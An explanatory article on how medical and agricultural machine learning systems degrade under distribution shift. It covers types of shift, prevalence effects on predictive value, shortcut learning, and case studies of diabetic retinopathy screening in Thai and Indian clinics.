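# How machine learning systems hold up under distribution shift in low-resource clinics and farms

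## What distribution shift is and why low-resource settings produce it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. It is a common reason why a system with excellent published accuracy performs worse than expected in practice. Patients at a rural clinic may be older or healthier than those in the training set, the camera may be cheaper, or the disease may be far rarer. These differences cause the model to make more mistakes, even though the model itself has not changed.

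Distribution shift can arise wherever people use machine learning, but it matters most when a model is used far from where it was developed. Developers often train medical and agricultural systems on images from well-equipped hospitals and research plots, then offer them to clinics and farms in low- and middle-income countries. Typical products grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, or identify crop diseases from phone photos of leaves. Places without specialists have the most to gain from these systems but the fewest people who would notice their errors.

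### What a held-out test measures

A machine learning model is a rule, f, that takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and returns a guess at the correct answer y, such as "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis". Developers build the rule by adjusting many numbers until its guesses fit a collection of example pairs (x, y). Statistical theory treats these pairs as random draws from a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and answer. That distribution depends on the disease, but also on who comes to the clinic, how ill they are, which machine takes the X-ray and who assigns the label y.

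Before release, developers usually set aside a random part of the examples and measure accuracy on that part alone. Because the split is random, the held-out pairs come from the same P(x, y) as the training pairs, so the share of correct answers estimates the probability that f(x) = y when (x, y) comes from P. The estimate can be very precise. With 3,100 independent test images and an accuracy of 99%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

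A clinic elsewhere has its own distribution, Q(x, y), and its staff care about accuracy under Q. More test images from P do not help them unless someone knows how P and Q are related. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point to two further difficulties. Developers tend to reuse the held-out set over many rounds of development, so information about it leaks into the model and the score becomes too optimistic. Images in the field also arrive without correct labels, which makes accuracy there hard or impossible to calculate.

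### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input. P(y) is the share of each answer in the population, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among cases and among non-cases. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. A similar case on a farm would be a leaf classifier trained on photographs of young plants and used on mature ones, where a given lesion still means the same disease. Such a model can still work if its training data included some inputs of the new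 type. Otherwise it has to extrapolate, and its predictions may not be accurate.

Prevalence shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Two hospitals may see identical-looking pneumonia at very different rates. A training set of leaf photographs may contain as many diseased leaves as healthy ones, while almost all the leaves in a farmer's field are healthy. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) P(y), so the correct probability of disease for a given image falls as the disease becomes rarer. A clinic that knows the new prevalence can make a simple correction by multiplying the model's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new prevalence to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

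Concept shift occurs when the correct answer for the same input changes. Butler and colleagues cite sepsis, which was redefined from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient record could be labelled differently before and after the change. Similarly, if a farm advisory service lowered the level of leaf damage at which it recommends spraying, some labels on last year's photographs would become wrong, though the photographs would still be usable. Castro and colleagues, who call differences in labelling between sites "annotation shift", see no general solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating part of the data again.

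Acquisition shift comes from a change in the camera, scanner, settings or operator. Castro and colleagues define it by adding a variable z for the physical reality behind the picture, such as the patient's anatomy. The image x is an imperfect measurement of z, and acquisition shift is a change in P(x | z). A hospital has this problem if it trains a model on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then uses it with a 1.5-tesla machine. So does a farmer whose old phone renders a green leaf slightly yellow. If the new device only alters colours, the result may amount to covariate shift. If it blurs the lesion away, P(y | x) changes too, because the image no longer shows the evidence needed to predict y.

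Real sites seldom face only one kind of shift. Butler and colleagues judge that mixed shifts are usual in healthcare, and they describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new patients, but it barely helps. The hospitals use different monitors, so the solution is to calibrate the measurements. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that shifts are also hard to diagnose because a change in the images and a change in prevalence can affect a model's outputs in much the same way. A clinic whose software suddenly flags three times as many people may have an outbreak or a new X-ray machine. Adjusting for prevalence is right if the cause is an outbreak but harmful if it is the machine.

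### Measures of accuracy, and what prevalence does to them

Most of these systems return a score, and the output counts as positive if the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so each pair of values applies to only one threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

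Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, which is useful when a model must choose among many crop diseases.

Sensitivity looks only at cases and specificity only at non-cases. Both therefore stay put under a pure prevalence shift, as does AUC. PPV and F1 do not. If π is the prevalence,

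PPV = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people in a hospital department where 20% have the disease, then on 1,000 people in a village where 2% have it.

| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 18 |
| True cases missed | 20 | 2 |
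| Non-cases flagged | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.26 |

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 in both places. In the hospital the odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 9 to 4. In the village they start at 1 to 49 and end at 9 to 49, so most people with a positive result are healthy. If everyone who tests positive in the village has to travel to a distant hospital for a second test, 98 of the 116 journeys per 1,000 people tested are unnecessary. Moving from the village to the hospital instead raises the number of missed cases from 2 to 20 per 1,000 people tested, with no change in sensitivity.

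A recent competition shows the effect with real models. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) asked teams to detect early cancerous change in the gullet from endoscopy images, and scored the 11 final entries at a ratio of 100 normal images to each abnormal one. Several entries separated the two groups well overall, but most had a low PPV at a threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal images. At that ratio and detection rate, a specificity of 90% gives a PPV of about 8%, and a specificity of 99% gives about 47%.

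### What "low-resource" means in practice

"Low-resource" covers several conditions that often occur together but need not. Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, warn against treating "Global South", "low- and middle-income" and "resource-constrained" as the same thing, since a capital-city hospital in a poor country may be better equipped than a rural clinic in a richer one. The practical conditions matter more for a machine learning system than the country's income, and each affects the system fairly directly.

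| Condition | What follows | Shift or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap or old cameras, scanners and phones | Images are darker, blurrier or differently coloured | Acquisition shift |
| Operators with little training | Framing, focus and lighting vary; more images are unreadable | Acquisition shift; fewer gradable images |
| Few specialists | Less experienced people label local data; nobody reviews the outputs | Concept shift between sets of labels; unnoticed errors |
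| Weak power and network | Uploads stall and devices shut down | Missing or late results; a further shift if the lost cases are unusual |
| Little local training data | Local patients, crop varieties and disease stages are absent from the examples | Covariate and prevalence shift of unknown size |

People often remove noisy or badly exposed images from training archives, which leaves mostly gradable images, meaning ones good enough for a diagnosis. Castro and colleagues count this quality control as a separate source of acquisition shift. The model then processes poor images for the first time in the clinic, where they may be common.

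Expensive equipment does not remove the problem. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC when tested on another. These scanners were professionally maintained, so the result gives little reason to expect a smaller loss with a hand-held camera in its sixth year of service.

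When weak power or a poor connection makes an upload fail, that is an ordinary breakdown rather than a distribution shift, and the patient goes home without an answer. Running the model on the phone or camera itself, called on-device inference, removes the need for a connection but usually requires a smaller model. Lost connections can still distort the data if the clinics that drop out are the most remote ones, with patients who differ from those elsewhere.

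The shortage of local data makes every other problem harder to correct. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of new data) and choosing a threshold both require local examples with trustworthy labels. Without them, a clinic is left with the threshold that suited the original site. Even within one country, hospital data are a poor substitute for data from a village clinic. Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients are typically sicker and that a family doctor has often filtered them already. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues cite a skin-disease model whose accuracy differed only slightly between groups of patients at its original site, but substantially more at a teledermatology clinic in Colombia.

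### How often performance drops at a new site

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or source not used to build it. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that reported both internal and external results for a total of 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the external data.

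Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. Chance alone would have made about half do worse, so 81% is well beyond chance. But that figure includes trivial losses, so a better summary is that about half of the algorithms got noticeably worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of them (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). According to *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, in the trade publication AuntMinnie, 46.5% changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, and under 5% improved by more than that.

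The review probably understates the drop in performance a clinic should expect. Only three of the studies collected any data prospectively, according to AuntMinnie, so nearly all the external tests used stored images and didn't involve a live operator or a new camera. The review also lists possible publication bias as a limitation, and a team whose model performed badly at a second hospital has little incentive to publish the result. However, the external datasets were typically smaller than the development ones, which makes individual drops noisy. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that was associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer cannot predict the likely drop from the study design.

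A separate review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results for 77 studies and found an average decrease of 6%. Individual results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. The two counts are reasonably consistent, with a modest typical loss and severe losses in the worst cases.

Newer reviews from late 2026, each covering a single disease, suggest that the spread persists. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, average sensitivity was similar in studies with internal validation only (0.92) and those with external validation (0.90), but the 95% prediction interval for the external figure, the range in which a further study's sensitivity should fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model that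 kept its accuracy at a hospital in Jammu, India (96.4% internally, 98.2% there), and a movement and handwriting model whose accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when its developers tested it on a language group they had left out of training. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that internal AUC rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUC drifted down.

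Many developers still skip external validation. Of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 (18.8%) included any, and most of those used another public dataset instead of patients from an independent hospital. Some public benchmarks, such as WILDS, test models on data from a different hospital or country, but that is still not the site where the buyer will use the model.

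### Shortcut learning

One well-documented cause of these losses is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a model that recognises cows by the grass around them fails on a cow at the beach. A random held-out test cannot expose this problem, because the cows in it stand on grass too. Several rules often fit the training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification, so the data do not identify the rule the designers intended.

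In the clearest medical example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network identified which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking images' pneumonia risk by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The pneumonia model trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same systems and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

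The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so that last figure is imprecise, but a controlled experiment makes the explanation more convincing. Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall prevalence, 5%, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on internal tests. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on internal tests but did not improve in Indiana, because it had used the difference in prevalence between the training sites as a shortcut.

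Models trained on farm images can also learn cues unrelated to disease. PlantVillage is a public set of 54,305 leaf photographs in 38 classes, which its makers took with a single camera against plain backgrounds. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a simple classifier on just eight background pixels from each image. It named the crop and disease correctly 49.0% of the time, against 2.6% for random guessing among equally common classes. The pixels hold no information about disease, so the classifier must have used traces of how and when each class was photographed.

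Training a model to ignore the background may not fully remove its reliance on it. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) added training images with the background removed or replaced, but their final model still scored 23.6% on backgrounds alone in a 15-class version of the dataset. They compare this with 6.7% for random guessing, but a fairer baseline is about 16%, the score from always naming the most common class. Some of the accuracy above that baseline may come from leaf outlines that were still visible after masking.

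Larger pretrained models do not solve the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that if a feature unrelated to disease is visible in an image and correlated with the label, nothing stops a classifier built on a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) from using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 foundation models for microscope images of tissue, with samples from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. That alone does not prove that a diagnosis built on these models relies on the centre, so the review recommends altering the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, to see whether the prediction changes.

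## Diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics: rejected images and slow connections

In Thai clinics, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease often returned no grade, or returned one only after a long wait for the photographs to upload. The grades it did return were mostly correct, so the problem was different from shortcut learning, which leads a model to give wrong answers at a new site.

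### The disease and the Thai screening programme

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, caused by high blood sugar. In its earlier, non-proliferative stages, small blood vessels swell and leak. In the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision. This is called diabetic macular oedema. About 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Many notice nothing until they have lost some sight, so health services use screening to try to find the disease earlier.

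The usual screening test is a fundus photograph, a colour picture of the retina taken through the pupil. Graders look for signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and place the eye on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the Thai results, "referable" retinopathy means moderate or worse, and "vision-threatening" retinopathy means severe or proliferative disease, or macular oedema.

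Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, of whom 200 are retinal specialists, according to Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of those doctors practise in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from a provincial hospital. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 with a target of 60% of diabetic patients in each region, but it reached fewer than half each year, partly because it had too few trained graders. Screening is free to patients. Staff take a single 45-degree photograph of each eye without drops to dilate the pupil, according to *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*. The English programme uses drops and takes two views of each eye.

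*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes clinics where a nurse took the photographs and made a first assessment. Most nurses felt able to say whether retinopathy was present but not how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks of patients, and typically got an answer one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and usually got a reply within days, sometimes hours. Including the time an image waited for its batch, the process could take up to 10 weeks, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

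### From photograph to referral

Google's system was meant to give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic. It worked in five steps:

1. The nurse photographs the patient's retinas with the clinic's fundus camera.
2. The clinic's computer uploads the images to a cloud server.
3. The model estimates whether each image is gradable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system rejects the image.
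4. If the image passes, the model grades the retinopathy and checks for macular oedema.
5. The system recommends either referral to an ophthalmologist or routine screening at a later date. Under the original study protocol, an ungradable image also led to a referral.

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the retrospective study, describes the model in more detail. The model is a convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images, and receives each photograph at 779 × 779 pixels. It returns scores between 0 and 1 for each level of retinopathy, for macular oedema, and for whether the image is gradable for each condition. Ten separately trained networks contribute to each score, and a set of thresholds converts the scores into a final grade.

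A strict gradability threshold rejects the images on which the model would probably make mistakes, which raises accuracy on the remaining images but leaves more patients without a result. A developer can therefore improve a system's published accuracy by having it reject more images, without improving its ability to recognise disease.

### The retrospective test

Before Google put the system in clinics, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on stored photographs from 7,517 patients across all 13 Thai health regions. The programme had taken the photographs in 2015 and 2017 with cameras from several manufacturers. This was a large external validation, since earlier tests had used patients from the United States and India. The study compared the system with 13 graders, one for each region, who included ophthalmologists, nurses and a technician.

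On 25,326 gradable images, the model detected referable retinopathy with a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 95.6%, compared with 73.4% and 98.0% for the graders. Individual graders' sensitivities ranged from about 41% to 91%. Of the 398 images with proliferative disease, the most serious form, the model missed 18 (4.5%) and the graders missed 56 (14.1%).

The model's real sensitivity was probably lower, because retinal specialists did not check every image. A panel of them judged all the images on which the model and the grader disagreed about referable disease, but only a sample of those on which they agreed. For the rest, the study treated the shared grade as correct, so a mistake that both made counted as a success for both. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the sample to estimate the results if the panel had judged every image. The model's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and its specificity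 to 93.4%, while the graders' sensitivity fell to 61.1%. The model still had a clear advantage, but by this estimate it missed about one referable image in seven instead of one in thirty.

The test also left out every image that the model or the grader marked as ungradable, which was 4,595 of 29,943 images, or about 15%. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had allowed for 20% when they planned the size of the study, and they acknowledge that the exclusion may have inflated the model's performance. Researchers can drop ungradable images from a test on stored photographs, but in a clinic the patient still needs a result.

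### What happened in 11 clinics

Beede and colleagues studied how nurses used the system in 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. Over eight months they visited regularly, watched eye screenings and interviewed staff, while a separate study measured the model's accuracy. Their study was observational and had no comparison group, so it can explain how problems arose but can't measure precisely how much time or money the system used or saved. Most of the team worked for Google, which makes their reports of the system's problems more credible.

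The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and some photographs had blurs or dark areas, which are examples of acquisition shift. Undilated pupils probably made the problem worse. They shrink in a bright room and let in less of the camera's light, which tends to make the photographs darker.

Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them past the quality check. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the possible cost and travel.

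The nurses may have been wrong that the rejected images were good enough. In the retrospective test, a specialist panel reviewed about 1,000 images on which the model and a regional grader disagreed about gradability, and sided with the model 71% of the time. Loosening the threshold would have let through some images that hid disease. The team kept the threshold and, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it returned work to the specialists, whose shortage was the reason for trying the system.

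Slow connections in several clinics also delayed screening because images took a long time to reach the server. One nurse said that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients", some of whom had been waiting since 6 a.m. Network faults sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments.

When the system worked, nurses valued it because it let them identify a positive case immediately, which led to quicker referrals. Before using it, several had hoped its results would support their own readings, which doctors sometimes dismissed.

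### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports the system's accuracy at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The analysis included 7,651 patients, who received the system's recommendation in real time. Retina specialists in the region also read every image as a safety measure, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct answers. The table gives the results for vision-threatening disease, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

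| | Deep learning system | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% (93.0–96.2) | 93.5% (91.7–95.0) |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |
| PPV | 79.2% (73.8–84.3) | 75.6% (69.8–81.1) |

The system found more of the true cases than the specialists did, with almost the same specificity. This is strong evidence that the model could read Thai photographs from working clinics. The comparison was also harder than in the retrospective test, where many of the graders were not doctors.

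The figures are less precise than the size of the study suggests. The confidence interval for accuracy extends more than one and a half percentage points either side. It would extend only about half a point if the figures came from all 7,651 patients, so the panel probably judged only a sample of them.

By the formula in the previous section, a PPV of 79% at this sensitivity and specificity implies that about 16% of the patients assessed had vision-threatening disease. Earlier community studies in Thailand had estimated this rate at about 6%. At that rate, the same system would have a PPV of about 56%.

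In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for reasons including retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and ungradable images. Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images in this study. This wide range suggests that conditions at individual clinics mattered a great deal, and that an average rejection rate would be a poor guide for a clinic deciding whether to adopt the system.

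Yuan and Lee (2022) accept in their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that the model performed well, but argue that its practical benefits remained unproven. For example, nobody had shown that patients were more likely to attend a referral if they received it on the spot. Nor had anyone validated solutions to slow internet or to problems with cameras and operators. They also point out that better detection does little good if the local health system can't treat the patients identified.

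A later trial in Tanzania, described in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), compared specialist attendance after AI-supported and standard screening, dividing 2,378 people between the two. Among those with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the AI group saw a specialist within eight weeks, roughly double the 18.2% in the standard group. Even with AI support, almost two-thirds of these patients did not see a specialist in that time.

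Google has since expanded the programme by licensing the model to partners in Thailand and India. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports over one million screenings across those two countries and Australia. That total is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show what share of images were rejected.

### How accuracy and rejection fit together

The prospective study and the observations in the clinics are consistent because they measure different things. Sensitivity and specificity describe the model's accuracy on the images it grades, while the rejection rate is the share of images it doesn't grade. A system can be right about 95% of the patients it grades while a large share of patients get no grade and are given an appointment at a distant hospital instead.

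Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 of them have vision-threatening disease. This 10% prevalence lies between the two Thai estimates above. The system cannot grade 200 of the patients, who have the disease at the same rate as the rest. For the other 800, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%, close to the figures in the prospective study.

| | Ungradable patients excluded | Ungradable patients all referred |
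|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | 800 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 80 | 100 |
| True cases referred | 72 | 92 |
| Non-cases referred | 36 | 216 |
| Total referrals | 108 | 308 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% |
| Specificity | 95% | 76% |
| PPV of a referral | 67% | 30% |

Referring everyone with an ungradable image slightly raises sensitivity, because it catches all 20 true cases among them, but it nearly triples the number of referrals. Of the 200 extra trips, 180 are by people without vision-threatening disease. A report that gave only sensitivity would omit these extra trips and make the policy look like an improvement. The trips would also be missing from a report that excluded patients with ungradable images.

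If the clinic instead sends these patients home with no follow-up, the system finds 72 of the 100 true cases. In general, if the model's sensitivity is s and it rejects a share r of the true cases, overall sensitivity is s(1 − r) + r when the clinic refers every rejected patient and s(1 − r) when it refers none.

Having specialists read the rejected images first, as in the amended Thai protocol, is a middle option. If they can read half of them and judge those correctly, they refer 10 true cases and send 90 people home. Total referrals fall from 308 to 218 with no loss of sensitivity, but specialists have to look at 200 extra sets of photographs per 1,000 patients.

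The example assumes that disease is equally common among patients with ungradable images, but it may be more common. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that people with ungradable images in a Scottish screening programme were older than those whose screening succeeded, with an average age of 72. Of 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable, 61.6% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. If 40 of the 100 true cases in the example were among the ungradable patients, a clinic that did not follow them up would find only 54 cases, even though the model's sensitivity on the images it graded would still be 90%.

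The example is also in terms of patients, while the Thai rejection rate of more than a fifth is a share of images. A patient normally has one photograph taken of each eye. If the system rejects 20% of images and one rejection is enough to require a referral, 20% of patients are affected if rejected images always come in pairs, and 36% if rejections are independent between the two eyes. The true figure is probably between these, because the same operator photographs both eyes in the same room with the same camera.

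### Why a cloud system slows down before it fails

The system's dependence on a server creates a problem that no measure of accuracy includes. Some simple arithmetic illustrates it, using assumed file sizes and speeds, not measurements from the Thai clinics. Suppose a nurse uploads four photographs per patient, one of each eye and one retake of each, and that each file is 4 megabytes. There are 8 bits in a byte, so this comes to

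4 × 4 × 8 = 128 megabits.

At 1 megabit per second, the upload takes 128 seconds, so the clinic can process 28 patients an hour. At a quarter of that speed, it takes 512 seconds, or about 8 and a half minutes, and the clinic can process only 7 patients an hour. A technician who tested the slower connection would still find the server reachable.

A queue makes the wait much longer than 8 minutes. If the nurse photographs a new patient every 5 minutes, the faster connection keeps up, but with the slower one each patient adds 3 and a half minutes to the backlog. The 20th patient gets a result about 76 minutes after the photographs, compared with 2 minutes on the faster connection. The nurse must then either keep patients in the waiting room or send them home to hear later, and sending them home loses the system's main advantage over emailing a specialist.

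Slow uploads also make rejected images take longer to replace. Because the quality check runs on the server, the nurse learns that a photograph is too dark only after uploading it, and by then the next patient may be sitting at the camera. A retake adds another 32 megabits to upload, which takes about half a minute on the faster connection and over two minutes on the slower one.

Shrinking each photograph before sending it would help clinics with slow connections. The cameras in the Thai programme produce images of 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, but the network in the retrospective test received only about 0.6 megapixels. Software in the clinic could send the smaller version first and upload the full one overnight in case a specialist needs to review it. A simple quality check on the clinic's own computer would warn the nurse about a dark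 or blurred image while the patient was still in position. Running the model on the device, as the cassava app Nuru does, would remove the upload altogether.

A clinic could also measure these delays directly. The primary outcomes of a later Thai trial included the AI system's downtime and failure rate, cost, and the share of patients who attended their referral, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2022).

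## Diabetic eye screening in India: changing the camera and the operator

The Thai system ran in clinics where nurses took the photographs. Three studies in India tested software for the same task with other cameras and operators. In the first, field workers carried a handheld camera from house to house, and the software found fewer than two-thirds of the eyes that needed referral. In the second, optometrists used a low-cost camera in public clinics. In the third, staff took the photographs across a large network of eye centres, and the software found 97% of severe cases. The studies also used different algorithms and definitions of disease, so the camera and the operator explain only part of the gap between the first and third results.

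### A handheld camera in people's homes

SMART India surveyed diabetes and eye disease in 20 parts of the country. Field workers with little training went door to door, photographing people's retinas through undilated pupils with a handheld Zeiss camera. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) ran the photographs through a commercial product, VISUHEALTH-AI DR. The Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed the product's algorithm on images of dilated eyes, so the camera, the pupils and the operators all differed from those in the training data. However, the product's stated uses included undilated photographs from this camera, so a buyer following the instructions would have used it in much the same way.

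The analysis covered 20,489 eyes of 11,199 people. Human graders found referable retinopathy (moderate or worse) in 772 eyes, or 3.8%, and judged another 16.0% ungradable. The algorithm flagged 484 of the 772 referable eyes, or 62.7%, and raised 1,151 false alarms, so 29.6% of its flags were correct. Nunez do Rio and colleagues call these percentages recall (sensitivity) and precision (PPV).

The low PPV is mostly due to low prevalence. The algorithm flagged 5.8% of the eyes that graders had not marked as referable, so its specificity was about 94%, close to that of the Thai system. With the same specificity and prevalence, an algorithm that found 95% of referable eyes would still have a PPV of only 39%. The low sensitivity is a more serious problem, and prevalence cannot explain it.

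Some of the 288 eyes that the algorithm failed to flag would still have led to a hospital visit, because the product also advises referral when it cannot grade an image. The results for individual sites imply that the algorithm graded between 143 and 256 of these eyes as non-referable and could not grade the rest. Its sensitivity on the diseased eyes it graded was therefore between 65% and 77%.

The algorithm was also at some disadvantage in the comparison, because human graders saw every photograph of an eye, including those centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The algorithm received only photographs centred on the macula, as its specifications required, so it could not detect lesions visible only in the others. Nunez do Rio and colleagues therefore describe their results as a worst case. The graders also often disagreed with one another. Their kappa for referable disease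 was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between the algorithm and the final grades was 0.47.

Sensitivity ranged from 26% (24 of 92 referable eyes) to 100% (12 of 12) across sites. Nunez do Rio and colleagues attribute much of this variation to image quality, but sites with more ungradable eyes did not consistently have lower sensitivity. The site with the lowest sensitivity had 8.1% ungradable eyes, while the site with the most, 38.8%, had a sensitivity of 71%. This may be because strict graders removed the hardest images from the count of referable eyes.

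The number of photographs per eye is a better guide. The algorithm received an average of at least 1.9 per eye at five sites and at most 1.5 at the other fifteen.

| | Five sites with more photographs per eye | Fifteen other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 5,206 | 15,283 |
| Referable eyes | 155 | 617 |
| Referable eyes flagged | 129 (83%) | 355 (58%) |
| Other eyes flagged | 396 (7.8%) | 755 (5.1%) |

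An eye counted as referable if the algorithm flagged any of its photographs, so each extra photograph gave another chance of both finding disease and raising a false alarm. Sites that took more photographs may also have had more careful field workers, and the figures are not enough to separate these explanations. Asking for a second macular photograph would still be easy to test.

### Training on the field workers' own photographs

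A year later, many of the same researchers trained a new model on photographs these field workers took with this camera. In *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2023), the model had an AUC of 0.985, a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0% using one macular and one optic-disc photograph of each eye. The optic-disc photograph added little, since the AUC was still 0.977 with the macular photograph alone.

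These figures are too optimistic for screening in homes. Software first selected the best photographs and removed ungradable ones, leaving 32,494 of 81,320 images. The team also added patients whom the field workers had photographed in eye clinics, to include more cases of serious disease. Retinopathy was referable in 88.8% of the clinic eyes and 4.7% of the community eyes. Simply ranking every clinic eye above every community eye, without using the images, would give an AUC of about 0.90 on the combined data.

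The model's AUC was 0.955 on the community eyes and 0.953 on the clinic eyes, both lower than the combined figure. The model may have learned to recognise the clinic, as the pneumonia model in the first section recognised the hospital. The clinic patients also had more advanced disease, which is easier to distinguish from a healthy retina, and that alone could raise the combined score.

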